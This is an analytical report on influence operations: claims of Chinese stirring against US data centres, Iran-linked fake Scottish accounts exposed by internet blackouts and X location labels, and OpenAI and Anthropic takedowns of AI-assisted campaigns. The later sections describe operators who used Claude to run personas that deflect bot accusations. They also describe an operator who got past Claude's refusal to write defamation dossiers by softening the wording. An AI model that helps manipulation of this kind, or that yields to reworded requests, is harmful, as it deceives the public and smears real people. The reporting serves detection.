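Linvill had told NPR in June that his group had not "found much" Chinese activity on data centres. Graphika had followed the debate on several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek said in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans were leading the online opposition and that Graphika had seen no large foreign operation. The exceptions she mentioned were a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally discussed American technology companies, and a group of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money.

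Industry groups drew a different conclusion from similar pages. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that they collected posts by accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland and blamed China and its proxies. One page, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers and was run from Bangladesh. It misled readers about its origin, but a Bangladeshi administrator is not evidence of a Chinese sponsor. The groups admitted they could not say how many of the posts China was behind.

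The threat-intelligence company Alethea also catalogued Russian, Chinese and Iranian material about data centres. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) accepts that the posts exist but objects that most translated or reposted American journalism, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest", but in its analysis it warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition".

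Richards is right that this catalogue mixes very different things. A Chinese state newspaper that covers American electricity bills under its own name isn't running a covert operation. Graham Webster, a China researcher at Stanford, told WIRED that such papers normally pick up stories from the American press. But Richards gives too much weight to whether a claim is true when judging covert influence. "Data Center Bandwagon" used accurate news stories, but its operators lied about who they were.

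### The accusation against the movement

The claim that China was behind the opposition was already common before OpenAI published anything. On 5 May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) called China an "all-purpose bogeyman" in the debate over AI. Later that month the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, blamed "foreign-sourced dark money", and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, alleged that foreign funders were supporting opponents of data centres.

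Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was investing in a huge data centre in Utah, said an investigation of internet addresses had uncovered "two cells" working for the Chinese government: the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies. Both denied it. NPR found from the nonprofit's tax documents that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to Richards. O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

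OpenAI's report appeared on 10 June. The same day, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on opinion about data centres. House Republicans had sent a similar request to the White House and the FBI the week before. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, soon grouped the report with these requests, treating it as one of several sources "alleging that China seeks to hobble America's AI industry" (FDD, 2026).

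Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel such claims, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted this would happen whatever the report concluded. Critics had good reason to worry, but most of this coverage anticipated misuse of the report rather than documenting it. The most damaging accusation, O'Leary's, came first and did not depend on the report.

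The report also does not support O'Leary and Burgum's allegation that foreign money was reaching American activists. OpenAI described people in China pretending to be Americans online, which is not evidence of who pays real residents.

Opponents of data centres found the theory insulting. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in northern Virginia, told Axios that she knew the opposition was genuine because she talked to people all over the country who wanted help stopping projects near their homes. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA compared the theory to the old complaint about "outside agitators".

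Polls support them. In May, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. University of Pennsylvania surveys, which used a different question, found that opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 percentage points between early spring and August, to 61%. The few dozen accounts that X suspended in January could hardly have caused that.

Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out secret payments to influencers or other opponents of data centres. But he saw little reason for China to pay anyone, since so many Americans were already arguing against data centres without being paid.

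## Accounts that fell silent: Iran and the Scottish independence debate

In June 2025 a group of X accounts that posed as supporters of Scottish independence stopped posting as Israel was bombing Iran and most Iranians were losing their internet connections. Outsiders can seldom see infrastructure signals without a platform's help, but anyone could see this one, and it didn't depend on how well the posts were written.

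UK Defence Journal, a British news site, reported that dozens of accounts, many of which had been posting hundreds of times a week, went quiet on 12 June. The site named three of them. The rest came from a list of more than 80 accounts that researchers at Clemson University had published nine months earlier. The silence therefore confirmed an existing suspicion, much as posting during Beijing working hours did for accounts that Twitter had already linked to China.

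### How Clemson tied the accounts to Iran

The list came from *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), which described a network that had posted about 250,000 times since late 2021. Its personas claimed to be British, and 90% claimed to be women. They backed independence, attacked Conservative politicians and, once the war in Gaza began, condemned Israel. Other users reposted them more than a million times. In early 2024 the network wrote at least 4% of the posts on X that mentioned both Scotland and independence, several times the share of the Scottish National Party's own account.

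Two clues pointed to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of its armed forces. The first was an apparently invented story about American whistleblowers at a naval base in Crete, published on a website that shared an internet address with three sites Microsoft had attributed to Iran. Three days later the fake British accounts began spreading it, under hashtags that nobody outside the network used. The second clue was the odd phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood", which the accounts used shortly after it appeared on a site linked to the Guard Corps. An AI model asked for natural English would probably have removed the phrase, but not the shared internet address.

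Linvill and Warren listed an account only if it had no identifiable person behind it, shared images made for the campaign, and belonged to a group of at least four accounts whose timing and software matched too closely for chance. These strict rules probably excluded some of the network, but they also kept anonymous Scots who merely held the same opinions off the list. X left many of the listed accounts online, so anyone could watch them go quiet in 2025.

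### Three blackouts

The reports disagree slightly about when the accounts stopped. UK Defence Journal's *Fiona and Iran's role in the Scottish independence debate* follows one account, "fiona", a self-described "proud Scottish lass" with about 2,300 followers, including some Scottish politicians. The account posted on 12 June, then stopped for 16 days from 13 June. The site dates Iran's internet blackout from 13 to 25 June, so the account resumed a few days after the internet returned. The timing fits an outage, but less "precisely" than the site claims.

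When "fiona" and similar accounts returned, they praised Iran's resistance to the United States for a few days and then went back to Scottish independence. It would be strange for a whole group of sincere anti-war activists to go silent for the same two weeks and then side with Iran, though one activist alone might have done so that month.

Iran cut its internet connections again on 8 January 2026. UK Defence Journal reported that the accounts "Fiona" and "jake" stopped posting, the latter just after announcing that crowds were surrounding a "Governor General" imposed on Scotland by London. *Hands full at home, Iran is seen slowing cyber attacks on UK* (Kington, 2026) quotes the head of the defence company Leonardo UK, who also noticed less pro-independence bot activity while Iran was crushing protests. The accounts might therefore have stopped because their operators had other work to do,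 which would still link them to Iran but would not show that the outage silenced them.

*Planning for the Next Iranian Internet Blackout* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that the third blackout began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 88 days. This time, some of the fake Scottish accounts kept posting. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) identifies at least 62 accounts linked to the Guard Corps, with personas in the British Isles and the Americas. The Jerusalem Post reported that these accounts were posting Iranian war propaganda within about a day of the first strikes.

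ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Iran now keeps approved users online while disconnecting everyone else. Of 97 verified Iran-based accounts, 64 posted during the January shutdown, and access was broader after February. The sample came from a list of accounts known to stay connected, so it can't show how many operators have this privilege. But it does show that an account posting through a blackout could still be Iranian.

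The operators, who have invented journalists elsewhere, also gave themselves away in other ways that spring. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) report in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* that one supposed Briton copied a post and accidentally put a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag. The change of subject on X, Instagram and Bluesky was far more conspicuous.

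### What silence is worth as evidence

A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another country, can make someone in Tehran appear to be in Amsterdam. But it still needs a working connection in Tehran, so an outage there can expose an operator whose location is otherwise well hidden.

How much it reveals depends on how often genuine accounts go quiet too. The usual way to express this is a likelihood ratio:

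**Likelihood ratio = P(silence | run from Iran) ÷ P(silence | genuine Scot)**

The top of the fraction is the probability that an account run from Iran falls silent, and the bottom is the probability that a real Scottish user's account does. Multiplying the pre-blackout odds that an account is run from Iran by this ratio gives the odds after it falls silent.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that an Iranian-run account has a 90% chance of falling silent, and a real Scot who usually posts many times a day has a 2% chance of posting nothing for the same 16 days. Silence is then 45 times as likely from the Iranian-run account (0.90 ÷ 0.02). For a real Scot who posts about once every 18 days, the chance of a 16-day gap is around 40%, so silence is only 2.25 times as likely from the Iranian-run account.

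| Probability that the account is Iranian before the blackout | After a frequent poster falls silent | After an occasional poster falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (an account picked at random from the debate) | 31% | 2% |
| 50% (an account that researchers already suspected) | 98% | 69% |

In the first row, odds of 1 to 99 become 45 to 99, a 31% probability that the account is not genuine. So even a very busy account that goes quiet is probably genuine if there was no other reason to suspect it. If it falls silent again in a second blackout, the same ratio raises the probability from 31% to 95%. For "fiona", the January silence was a better test than the June one because UK Defence Journal had already singled out the account, so it could not have chosen it for going silent in January.

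Several accounts stopping together is stronger evidence than one stopping alone, but multiplying their individual chances can exaggerate how much stronger. If three busy Scots each had an independent 2% chance of going quiet, all three would do so about eight times in a million. But real users can also stop together for a shared reason, such as a fault at X or a wave of suspensions. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio for the group can't rise much above 900, however many accounts are in it.

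Searching for silent accounts after an outage can also cast suspicion on genuine ones. If each of 10,000 genuine, busy accounts had a 2% chance of going silent, about 200 would become suspects. UK Defence Journal partly avoided this problem because it was already following a small sample of accounts, all of which stopped posting in June. It did not publish a comparison with ordinary independence supporters. One reader asked in the comments whether anyone had checked accounts promoting Reform UK, a rival party. The reader was right to ask, and the best comparison would be with accounts on both sides that had posted equally often before the blackout.

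*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often accounts fall silent. Of the 8,200 politically engaged accounts in its sample, all of which claimed to be in the United States, 1,317, or 16%, had no recorded posts in 21 weeks. Many of these had probably been abandoned long before, so the figure is too high for accounts that post every day, but it does show that silence is common on X.

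### X's country labels

In November 2025, X gave outsiders a second way to check. A new "About this account" panel shows the country or region X infers from an account's internet addresses, how often its username has changed, and the app store it connects through. A VPN can disguise the internet address without changing the app store.

The accounts that UK Defence Journal had been following appeared to be in the Netherlands but had connected through Iran's app store, which the Journal called proof. BBC's *How X's new location feature exposed big US politics accounts* found the same combination on other supposedly Scottish accounts, all with very small followings. Linvill looked up accounts he had long suspected and found one labelled "Iran Android App".

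The panel also showed that much larger accounts in American politics were based abroad. "TRUMP_ARMY_", which had more than half a million followers and whose post Donald Trump had just shared, was in India. A fan account for Ivanka Trump with about a million followers was in Nigeria, and a "proud Democrat" account with 52,000 was in Kenya. Some of the people running these accounts may simply like American politics, and others were probably after advertising money. Linvill told NPR that most were likely "just people engaging in capitalism", in a report carried by Michigan Public, *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025).

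Chuai and colleagues found some support for this. They compared 4,100 accounts whose label contradicted their claim to be in the United States with 4,100 whose label matched it. The mismatched accounts had posted more cryptocurrency content and apparent scams, but leaned no further left or right. After the labels appeared, they posted 13.1% less than expected from the comparison group, while the average response per post did not detectably change. The label seems to have worried the accounts' operators more than it informed readers, who have to open a profile to see it.

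X's head of product said the data was 99% accurate, which the BBC could not confirm. Three NBC journalists found that X placed them in countries they had recently visited. Such mistakes could have serious consequences for the people mislabelled. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", one of which seems to belong to a man who really was in Gaza. He had once studied in London, and X had labelled his account as connected through the British app store. X could easily make the opposite mistake with an Iranian student in Glasgow and place the student in Iran.

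X warns readers when it suspects a VPN, and it lets users display a region instead of a country. The region option protects people in dangerous places but makes the location label less useful. In Clemson's 2026 network, five accounts showed the "Iran Android App" and ten showed only "West Asia". Linvill expected operators to adapt by making their accounts appear to have been created in the West. He told NPR that, for now, the labels are most useful as additional evidence about accounts already under scrutiny.

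### How many fake Scots?

The most widely repeated figure, 26%, comes from Cyabra, an Israel-based company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra's *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran's Influence Operation* claims that 26% of profiles discussing Scottish independence in May and June 2025 were fake, and that hundreds stopped posting on 13 June. The political magazine Holyrood gives the underlying count as more than 1,300 of just over 5,000 users.

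Cyabra's summary doesn't explain how the company decided that a profile was fake or how often its method is wrong. The error rate matters because a method that wrongly flagged one in ten genuine users would label about 500 of 5,000 real people as fake.

The silence is also weaker evidence for Cyabra's accounts than for Clemson's. Cyabra counted a little over 3,000 posts by the fake profiles in six weeks, an average of between two and three each. If that count is complete, these are the occasional posters in the table above, and a large minority would have been silent for 16 days even without a blackout. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they were Iranian, though some may well have been.

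News outlets then made the estimate sound bigger. A UK Defence Journal headline attributed 26% of recent independence posts to Iran, though Cyabra had counted profiles. The Times of Israel's *Report claims to expose Iran-backed bots targeting UK* turned Cyabra's 224 million "potential views" into 200 million people reached, about three times the population of the United Kingdom. Recorded engagements came to about 126,000. Clemson's figure of at least 4% is far better documented, but it measures posts in early 2024, so neither figure can be used to confirm or refute the other.

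Sceptics also questioned the inference. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the blackout "one way to identify fake accounts" in *Iranian Blackout Affected Misinformation Campaigns* (2025), and a reader commented beneath the post that a single event was "not exactly proof of anything". The objection was fair in July 2025. The second silence and the app-store labels have since resolved most of it for the accounts that researchers tracked individually, but not for Cyabra's 1,300.

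Opponents of independence quickly used the reports. Christine Jardine, a Liberal Democrat MP, said in the Scottish Liberal Democrats' *Dozens of pro-independence accounts go dark after Israeli strikes on Iran* (2025) that nationalists liked to call themselves a grassroots movement but these accounts seemed "more autocrat than Alba" (Alba is the Gaelic name for Scotland). In the Scottish Parliament, the Conservative Murdo Fraser asked whether ministers were concerned that Iran was actively backing their "central policy objective".

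Angus Robertson, the Scottish Government's external affairs secretary, accused Fraser of trying to smear people who believed in independence, and pointed out that most members of the parliament shared that belief. UK Defence Journal complained that Robertson had missed its distinction between fake accounts and genuine activists. But Robertson was answering Fraser, whose question had already blurred that distinction. His reply left out the practical problem for his own side. Clemson's Ella Murray told Euronews that real Scottish and Irish users had been talking to the fake accounts, and Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, complained that elected SNP politicians had shared some of the accounts' material.

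## A research centre run from Russia: Operation Dark Clark, 2026

Outsiders linked the fake Scottish accounts to Iran from the accounts' public activity. OpenAI had a much closer view of a Russian campaign in Latin America, because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls the campaign "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the persona the operators apparently used to control the Social Research Center.

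The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location with VPNs.

### Reports to the boss

The operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. They had it translate and edit documents and, above all, draft progress reports for an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny notes that in most of the cases those reports described, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create the campaign's material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

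The operators may have used other AI models for the rest of the operation, but they hardly needed one for the Social Research Center. They used Mia Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). The researchers interviewed experts and wrote about the Indian diaspora and India's relations with Latin America. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published by the centre, many of them original research.

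It isn't obvious how any of this would hurt Ukraine. The operators may have wanted a respectable organisation in place before they had a use for it, or just something to show their superiors, but both explanations are guesses.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the centre with Peace Data, the 2020 site that commissioned freelancers. Some of Peace Data's writers noticed their editors pushing a political line. The centre's staff, by contrast, seem to have done honest research on a subject with little connection to the campaign, so a sceptical reader could probably have read all 60 articles without finding anything wrong.

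The progress reports exposed the campaign because they brought together activities that looked unrelated from outside, including a research centre, a school event in Lima and a news story in Poland. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut at work, as many people do, and that "it helped get them caught".

### A school event in Lima

The best-documented episode began in May 2026. By their own account, the operators set up an email address that appeared to belong to the Regional Directorate of Education in Lima, Peru, and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

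The operators reported that some schools followed the instructions and sent back photographs. They also claimed to have placed stories in Peruvian and Polish media accusing Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America. After a Polish outlet reported on a school event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed refusing entry to Bandera's declared supporters. OpenAI concluded that the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles".

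The end of this chain is better documented than the beginning. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported an event at a school, and OpenAI found the matching press stories and the politician's reaction. The operators are the only source for the number of schools and the photographs. A school could have planned such an event itself, and the operators could have claimed it later, though the subject would be an odd choice for a school in Lima. Any school that kept the email could show whether the operators prompted the event.

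A school that doubted the email could also have telephoned the directorate on a number it already had. That check could work even if nothing in the wording of the request looked foreign or suspicious.

The politician's reaction put Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, which covers amplification by politicians and celebrities. Category Six would have required something like an actual entry ban or a credible threat of violence.

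The rating is correct by the scale's rules, but it reflects a single success for the operators. The Social Research Center, the most elaborate part of the campaign, apparently did not contribute to that success. A far-right politician in Poland may also have needed little persuading about Bandera.

### Claiming other people's work

OpenAI had to check the operators' claims one by one because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The company warned that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The operators were writing to someone who presumably decided whether to keep paying them, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

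The same habit makes it harder to identify the operators. They claimed credit for two attacks on Argentina's president, Javier Milei, that investigators had already connected to Politology, a Russian influence network also known as La Compania. One was an invented story that Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and the other was graffiti in Buenos Aires. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and about Wagner, the mercenary group that Yevgeny Prigozhin ran alongside the Internet Research Agency.

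Politology grew out of Prigozhin's operations and survived his death in 2023. According to Lautman, the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported in February 2026, using leaked documents, that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had taken over the network. If the Dark Clark operators worked for Politology, they were reporting on their employer's work. But they could also have read about Politology's stunts and borrowed them, as they borrowed other events.

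A separate investigation in July found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were linked to a man who coordinated its activities in the Central African Republic, and the investigators did not connect the subscriptions to Dark Clark. OpenAI said the evidence suggested a link between Dark Clark and Politology but did not name a culprit. That seems right, given how unreliable its main witnesses were.

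### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", used AI much more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles under their names. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

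*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators prepared a submission. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to check the draft against one outlet's guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, which the operators could accept before asking for a covering email to the editor. They also asked it to write a professional biography for one persona, "Michael Harrison", who had accounts on X, Facebook and the publishing site Medium.

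The articles passed through very different kinds of scrutiny. Another persona, "Ervin B. Hoskins", posted in the community section of the progressive American site Daily Kos. The site's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but staff do not review community posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the personas, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. Middle East Monitor later took down their author pages.

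A column by Hoskins about the war also reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. He found it thoughtful and suited to his readers, and he did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either.

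Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic", and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. That is plausible, and Adlerstein's reaction supports it. It is hard to say how much ChatGPT helped, because nobody knows how many pitches editors turned down. Some outlets readily accept outside opinion articles, and a competent human translator might have done nearly as well, though more slowly.

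The articles' arguments could still have been right. As Mina points out, an article can make a fair criticism of American policy while hiding who prepared it. An editor who checked every fact in Hoskins's column might have found nothing to correct.

The same operators did much worse with social media comments. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) describes more than two dozen batches of hostile Persian replies to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in Britain. The operators often posted comments within minutes of one another, and most received only a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted views of the posts they commented on, so an unread comment under a popular post looked like a success.

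OpenAI rated the articles at Category Four and the comments at Category Two. It said that across the 30 operations it had exposed over two and a half years, campaigns that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. The scale partly guarantees this result, because uncritical coverage in mainstream media qualifies an operation for Category Four. But one of the outlets that published the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, far more than the personas could have attracted on their own, though it is unclear how many of those followers read the articles.

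OpenAI thought a commercial firm might have run the campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm. OpenAI had banned all the operation's ChatGPT accounts by August 2026, yet the *Star* ran Hoskins's column in September and another article by one of the personas appeared in October. The operators may have written these before the ban or used another tool. The ban did not warn the editors still receiving submissions.

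### The International Burke Institute

About six weeks before the Dark Clark report, OpenAI exposed another Russian-linked research organisation, the International Burke Institute, which was a much cruder fake. It described itself as an "expert community" in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led the company to the institute's website and the wider campaign.

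On its website, the institute claimed Francis Fukuyama, Noam Chomsky and a wide range of other famous people as its experts. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The sample didn't include the institute's reports criticising France, Germany and other supporters of Ukraine. Those reports appear to have been the institute's own work.

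Some of the borrowed articles also had the wrong authors. Kate Hooper and two colleagues at the Migration Policy Institute, an American research body, wrote one of them. The Burke Institute credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used Howell's real photograph. A person or a program had probably confused the two names.

Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list of experts included at least three current or former members of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works. None of them had heard of the institute. The children's agency UNICEF denied being a partner, but the website continued to list it as one. The institute published a heated statement, with no named author, disputing the French newspaper *Le Monde*'s coverage of OpenAI's findings. The statement did not address UNICEF's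 denial.

Brandt writes that AI allowed the operators to promote the institute without the language mistakes that used to give campaigns away. That is true of the posts ChatGPT wrote after the operators told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. But they did not use ChatGPT for the website's articles. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the Germans' nickname for that coalition of red, yellow and green parties. A Telegram channel in the same network, "American Observer", promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

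The Burke Institute's posts got few views, but Telegram channels linked to the campaign generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta removed related activity on Facebook and Instagram and reported that the operators had tried to put fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic sites.

OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. The company could not tell how these people were connected to the operators in Russia, so they may have known as little as the researchers in Latin America.

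### What an editor, an employee and a scholar could have checked

The three operations misled different people, and each of those people had access to different evidence.

| Person | Useful check | What it could have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scholar on the Burke Institute's list | Look at the site's list of experts | The affiliation was false | Who ran the site |
| An editor who received a Hoskins column | Speak to the author live and contact someone who had met him | The author was not the American he claimed to be | Who had commissioned the column |
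| An employee of the Social Research Center | Ask to meet Mia Clark and find out which company paid the salaries | The centre was hiding its owners | The emails to Peruvian schools and the forged documents |

The scholar's check was the quickest and most certain, because scholars know which organisations they have joined. But nobody has a reason to look at the website of an institute they have never heard of. A reader unsure whether to trust the institute could have emailed one of its listed experts or searched online for a sentence from an article. Neither check would have revealed a link to Russia, since a dishonest website with no political sponsor might also invent affiliations and copy articles.

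Searching for Hoskins would have been less useful to an editor. It would have turned up earlier articles, a biography and several social media profiles, all of which the operators had supplied.

His profiles did contain one clue that the operators had not written. X showed that the account connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram placed him in Iran. The X label alone would have justified asking where he was, but not rejecting him, since an American freelancer could live in West Asia. Meta removed his Instagram account in August, before the Florida column appeared. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026) reports that his author photograph was AI-generated, according to OpenAI's checking tool.

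The name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The name is so common that an editor who rejected everyone using it would soon have turned away a real writer.

PeaceVoice responded to the exposure by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions. This deals with only part of the problem, because a writer with a false identity can write without AI, and an honest contributor may use ChatGPT to improve a draft. A newspaper that relies on an intermediary would be better protected if it knew whether the intermediary had ever spoken to the author.

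The employees could not have learned anything from the quality of the centre's work, because they had done it themselves. But they did have a record of who paid them, which an outsider would find hard to get. If the payments came from a company with no visible connection to the centre, that would have been a good reason to ask who owned it. But an innocent employer can also use an overseas payroll company, and an employee who asked too many questions could lose a paid research job that otherwise seemed genuine.

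## Persona networks and newsrooms run with AI, 2025 to 2026

The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. By spring 2025, a commercial influence service was already giving AI a larger role. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an unnamed operator that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for paying clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when they should comment on, like, share or ignore other people's posts.

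The operator kept a structured record of each persona's characteristics, past interactions and political themes, according to The Hacker News (2025). This helped Claude keep each persona consistent across conversations and both platforms. Claude also wrote prompts for two image generators and assessed the pictures they produced. Personas had instructions to reply with humour or sarcasm if someone accused them of being bots, as many real people would.

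People still chose the clients and the politics. The service ran at least four campaigns, in which its personas praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, supported politicians in Kenya and talked to Iranians about cultural identity. The aims resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that any government was involved.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, probably hundreds per persona, though some of those users may only have received a like. Anthropic doesn't say how many replied or whether any were activists. Nothing the personas posted went viral, which seems to have suited the operator, who preferred long-lived accounts with moderate opinions.

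Anthropic discovered the service by examining how people were using Claude. The company uses classifiers to check requests and answers for signs of harm, along with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can spot patterns. A Facebook user who encountered one of these personas would have had much less evidence to judge it by.

### Seventy newsrooms and one advertising agency

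Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations that used Claude. One consisted of about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the sites' stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

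Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. The network told Claude to write every article in the same format, with a fixed length and three or four links to other pages, so that the articles could be published automatically. They appeared under the names of invented journalists. Sometimes the network had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. Anthropic thinks whoever was paying decided which side to take.

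Three things tied the sites together:

- **Timing and wording.** On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Only the tone varied, to suit readers in different regions.
- **Registration.** The operators registered the domains from France within a single ten-week period in mid-2025. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July.
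- **Hosting.** All the sites ran from one deployment, meaning a single installation of the software that served them. Its identifier led to one operator's account.

The matching stories alone would have been weak evidence, since newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency often publish the same text at almost the same time. A legitimate publisher might also launch many local sites in one summer and host them together, but it would have no good reason to invent the reporters and present the sites as independent. The shared deployment was the strongest link because it connected all the sites to one account, however different their articles looked.

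Anthropic dates the signs of coordination to the burst of articles on 11 September, but also says it found the Claude account through a wider investigation of influence operations in the region, so it is less clear what came first.

Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, whose government the articles usually supported on mineral deals and the dispute with Rwanda. Yet only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total, were about the country. Much of the rest may have been filler, as the network designed its articles to raise the sites' search rankings. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict, but it could not identify any customer and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

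The network had little contact with real activists. An X account that called itself a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of the network's accounts, but Anthropic doesn't establish who ran that account. Few real people responded to the articles, and Anthropic put the network at Category Two of the Breakout Scale. The company says it stopped the operation early. The audience was still small by then, but the network had already produced a lot of content.

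### Political software for sale in Malaysia

In a campaign aimed at Malaysian voters, AI made fewer of the day-to-day decisions but wrote much of the software. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and displayed their results on dashboards. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilişim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) reports that the campaign supported the sitting prime minister.

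The software combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty. It made new accounts look established before using them. Customers could choose how many artificial views each target would receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

A fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", rewrote real Malaysian reporting under invented names. It also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets after removing any mention of their source.

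The platform targeted real civil-society groups. The operator had Claude help produce dossiers with false allegations against several of them and an opposition politician, although Claude's own research found nothing to support the claims. Claude refused some requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and went on building much the same thing. The refusals evidently made the work harder, but it continued on Claude until a ban.

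Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems. It saw no sign that the campaign had spread among real users, and rated it Category Two. One dashboard showed millions of views for a senior government official, but a company that sells artificial views has a reason to show its customers large numbers.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, opened an investigation that soon stalled. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reports that the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament on 23 November that the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic to reply and had no new information. Wan Saiful Wan Jan, an MP, complained that she had given the same answer on 11 November.

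The platform's operator had also sought a contract with the regulator, the MCMC, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. If the company approached the MCMC, their correspondence could help the regulator's investigation.

### A radio station in Bangui

The operation with the clearest route to a real audience already had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on FM from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, a civil-society project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

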